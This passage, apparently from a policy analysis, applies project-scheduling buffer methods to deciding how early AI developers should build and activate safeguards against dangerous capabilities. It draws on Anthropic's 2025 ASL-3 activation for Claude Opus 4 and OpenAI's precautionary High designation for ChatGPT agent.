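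The calculation assumes that the tenth month of lateness does as much harm as the first, which is probably wrong for misuse. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), someone trying to make a biological weapon would need to use the model persistently for weeks or months. A three-day delay in adding a safeguard may therefore do little harm, though a six-month delay may do a great deal.

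Baker and Trietsch allow for this kind of risk by including a penalty that grows with the square of the delay. If the penalty for being one month late is 19 units, it is 76 for two months and 171 for three. This penalty raises the best buffer in the example with independent errors from 9 months to about 12.

The harm from theft is closer to a fixed penalty. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that thieves with a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could run it on their own machines, beyond the company's monitoring. Finishing the security work a month later wouldn't undo that. If being late at all were as bad as 50 months of waiting, and further delay added no harm, the best buffer would again be 9 months. Doubling the penalty would lengthen it to 11 months.

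A target for the miss probability doesn't account for the length of the delay. Baker and Trietsch warn that schedulers who set such targets for convenience can end up with a few jobs that are extremely late. In the planner's example, with normal errors, the 9-month buffer fails 5% of the time, and the safeguard is then 2.3 months late on average. In the earlier variation, where the forecasting rule is right 95% of the time and otherwise 20 months too late, the same buffer fails 5.4% of the time, but the safeguard is then about 10 months late on average.

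Long tails matter even more for a planner who wants very low risk. In that variation, raising k from 19 to 99 lengthens the best buffer from about 12 months to 23, while with normal errors it adds less than four months. The planner has to cover the unlikely curve completely, and the calculation does little to determine how early that curve should cross.

A developer can sometimes avoid the harm by holding a model back. OpenAI promises in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) not to release a model with "High" capability until it is confident it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A late safeguard would then delay a product, and k would mostly reflect lost business. But someone could still steal an unreleased model, and OpenAI expects that some other organisations won't take the same precautions. A government planning for the first crossing by any developer therefore can't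 rely on one developer's promise.

For some harms, nobody can estimate k. For a biological weapon, the planner would need to know how likely a month without protection is to lead to an attack and how many people the attack would kill. OpenAI says that even its assessments of what its models can do rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people would make such weapons. Treating the harm as infinite doesn't help, because the rule then recommends an infinite buffer. It is more useful to start from a proposed buffer, calculate the k it implies under different correlations, and ask whether the people responsible would defend that number.

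### Two early activations in 2025

By the same arithmetic, a safeguard that already exists is worth switching on once the chance that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 1/(k + 1). At k = 99, the cutoff is 1%, so waiting for proof would delay the safeguard far too long. Anthropic and OpenAI both activated safeguards without proof in 2025, although neither described the decision as this kind of calculation.

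Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used before. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this, but couldn't rule out that the model needed the protections. Opus 4 was clearly better than its predecessor on some related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried. Anthropic noted that it takes longer to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold as the model gets closer to it.

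Anthropic's previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold, but the company expected later models to come close. It decided to protect the next model so that the company would have safeguards ready before it might need them and could start finding their faults. Its policy also puts the burden of proof on the developer because, according to Anthropic's announcement, the stricter standard applies both to a model that has reached a threshold and to one that the company hasn't yet shown to be sufficiently far below it.

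OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs. It treated the model as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) quoted an employee who shared that doubt but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards.

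The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature, while the earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. It did no better than earlier models on a set of virology problems. Experts who tried it thought it could speed up research considerably, but also found mistakes that could set back a moderately experienced attacker by months. OpenAI regarded its tests as a lower bound on what the model could do. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model over it. OpenAI later treated gpt-5-thinking as High too, again as a precaution and without definitive evidence.

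Early protection took staff and computing power, and it blocked some legitimate uses. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls, and 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles. Its classifiers, which are AI models that check requests and answers, needed a moderate amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. OpenAI set its filters to catch as much dangerous material as possible, even if they also blocked safe uses. On a set of particularly difficult examples, OpenAI's main monitor caught 84% of the material it was meant to catch, but 35% of what it flagged was harmless.

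It is hard to estimate the cost of one month's early protection from these figures, because much of the building work would have been necessary soon anyway. Acting early mainly brought that work forward and added some months of running costs. OpenAI also put first versions of its safeguards on o3 and other models below the High threshold, and used the experience to improve the technical systems and fix problems in human review. Such benefits lower the net cost of protecting a model a month early, and so raise k. Anthropic could also remove its protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 didn't need them, but nobody can take back stolen weights.

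OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent drew on more than a year of work. If that is typical, the 12-month build in the planner's example is not excessive.

Protection depends on how well a safeguard works as well as on whether it is ready in time. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), a safety lead at OpenAI said the safeguards needed "near perfection". Suppose a safeguard stops 90% of attacks and has a 95% chance of being ready at the crossing. An attack at that moment has a 14.5% chance of getting through. Lengthening the buffer to raise the chance of being ready to 99% reduces this to about 11%, while improving the safeguard to stop 99% of attacks reduces it to 6%. A planner with spare engineers might do better to improve the safeguard than to start it earlier.

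Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether every part of a safeguard is ready. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of OpenAI's system card, criticizes the company for not saying whether it had put its High-level security controls in place. It adds that the standard was too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim that the controls were in place.

### Watching the buffer

The crossing happens once, but the planner can revise the plan many times before it. In critical chain scheduling, Leach divides the buffer into thirds to decide when to act. While delays have used less than a third of the buffer, the project team does nothing. When delays reach the middle third, the team works out how to recover the lost time, and when they reach the last third, it carries out that plan. Teams usually check the buffer every week, and at least once a month.

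With a 9-month buffer, the planner would start preparing after losing 3 months of it and act after losing 6. Between those points, the planner would settle the details of the response so that nobody has to decide in a hurry. Besides speeding up the build, the developer could use the measures OpenAI lists for risky releases, which are delaying the model, limiting who can use it or turning off some features.

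New evaluations can show how much of the buffer is left, but measurement errors will cause some false alarms. With the example's evaluation noise, measurement error alone would make the buffer appear to have lost 3 months about 11% of the time and 6 months less than 1% of the time. These rates are tolerable because the first alarm only leads to planning. With an interval as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, the rates rise to about 29% and 13%, and the planner would often take expensive action needlessly. Under Leach's rule, the planner would take no action over the two and a half months that Opus 4.6 appeared to use up.

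Leach's second rule, for long projects, may suit AI better. It calls for action when four results in a row move in the same direction, even if the buffer is still large. If nothing has changed and the measurement errors are independent, four results will look steadily worse only one time in 24. OpenAI argued similarly about ChatGPT agent, since no single improvement over its earlier models seemed decisive. The rule can detect faster progress but can miss an error that affects every model equally, such as a set of tasks that makes them all look too weak.

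Fixed thirds also don't account for how uncertainty changes as the crossing gets closer. Herroelen and Leus argue that schedulers should update the size of the project buffer as they re-estimate the chance of finishing on time. Suppose the planner is halfway through the 21-month forecast and the expected date hasn't changed. Errors in the pace of progress now have half as long to build up, so the margins for inputs and model error shrink to 2 and 3.5 months, while the margin for evaluation noise stays at 4. The pooled buffer for a 5% risk is then 5.7 months. A planner who has lost 3.3 of the original 9 months is therefore as well protected as at the start, although under Leach's first rule they would already need a recovery plan. Recalculating the miss probability after each evaluation avoids that false alarm.

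None of this helps if a model crosses the threshold between two evaluations. OpenAI runs some of its tests during training, which gives it earlier warning than testing only the finished model. Governments and other outsiders get that warning only if OpenAI shares it.
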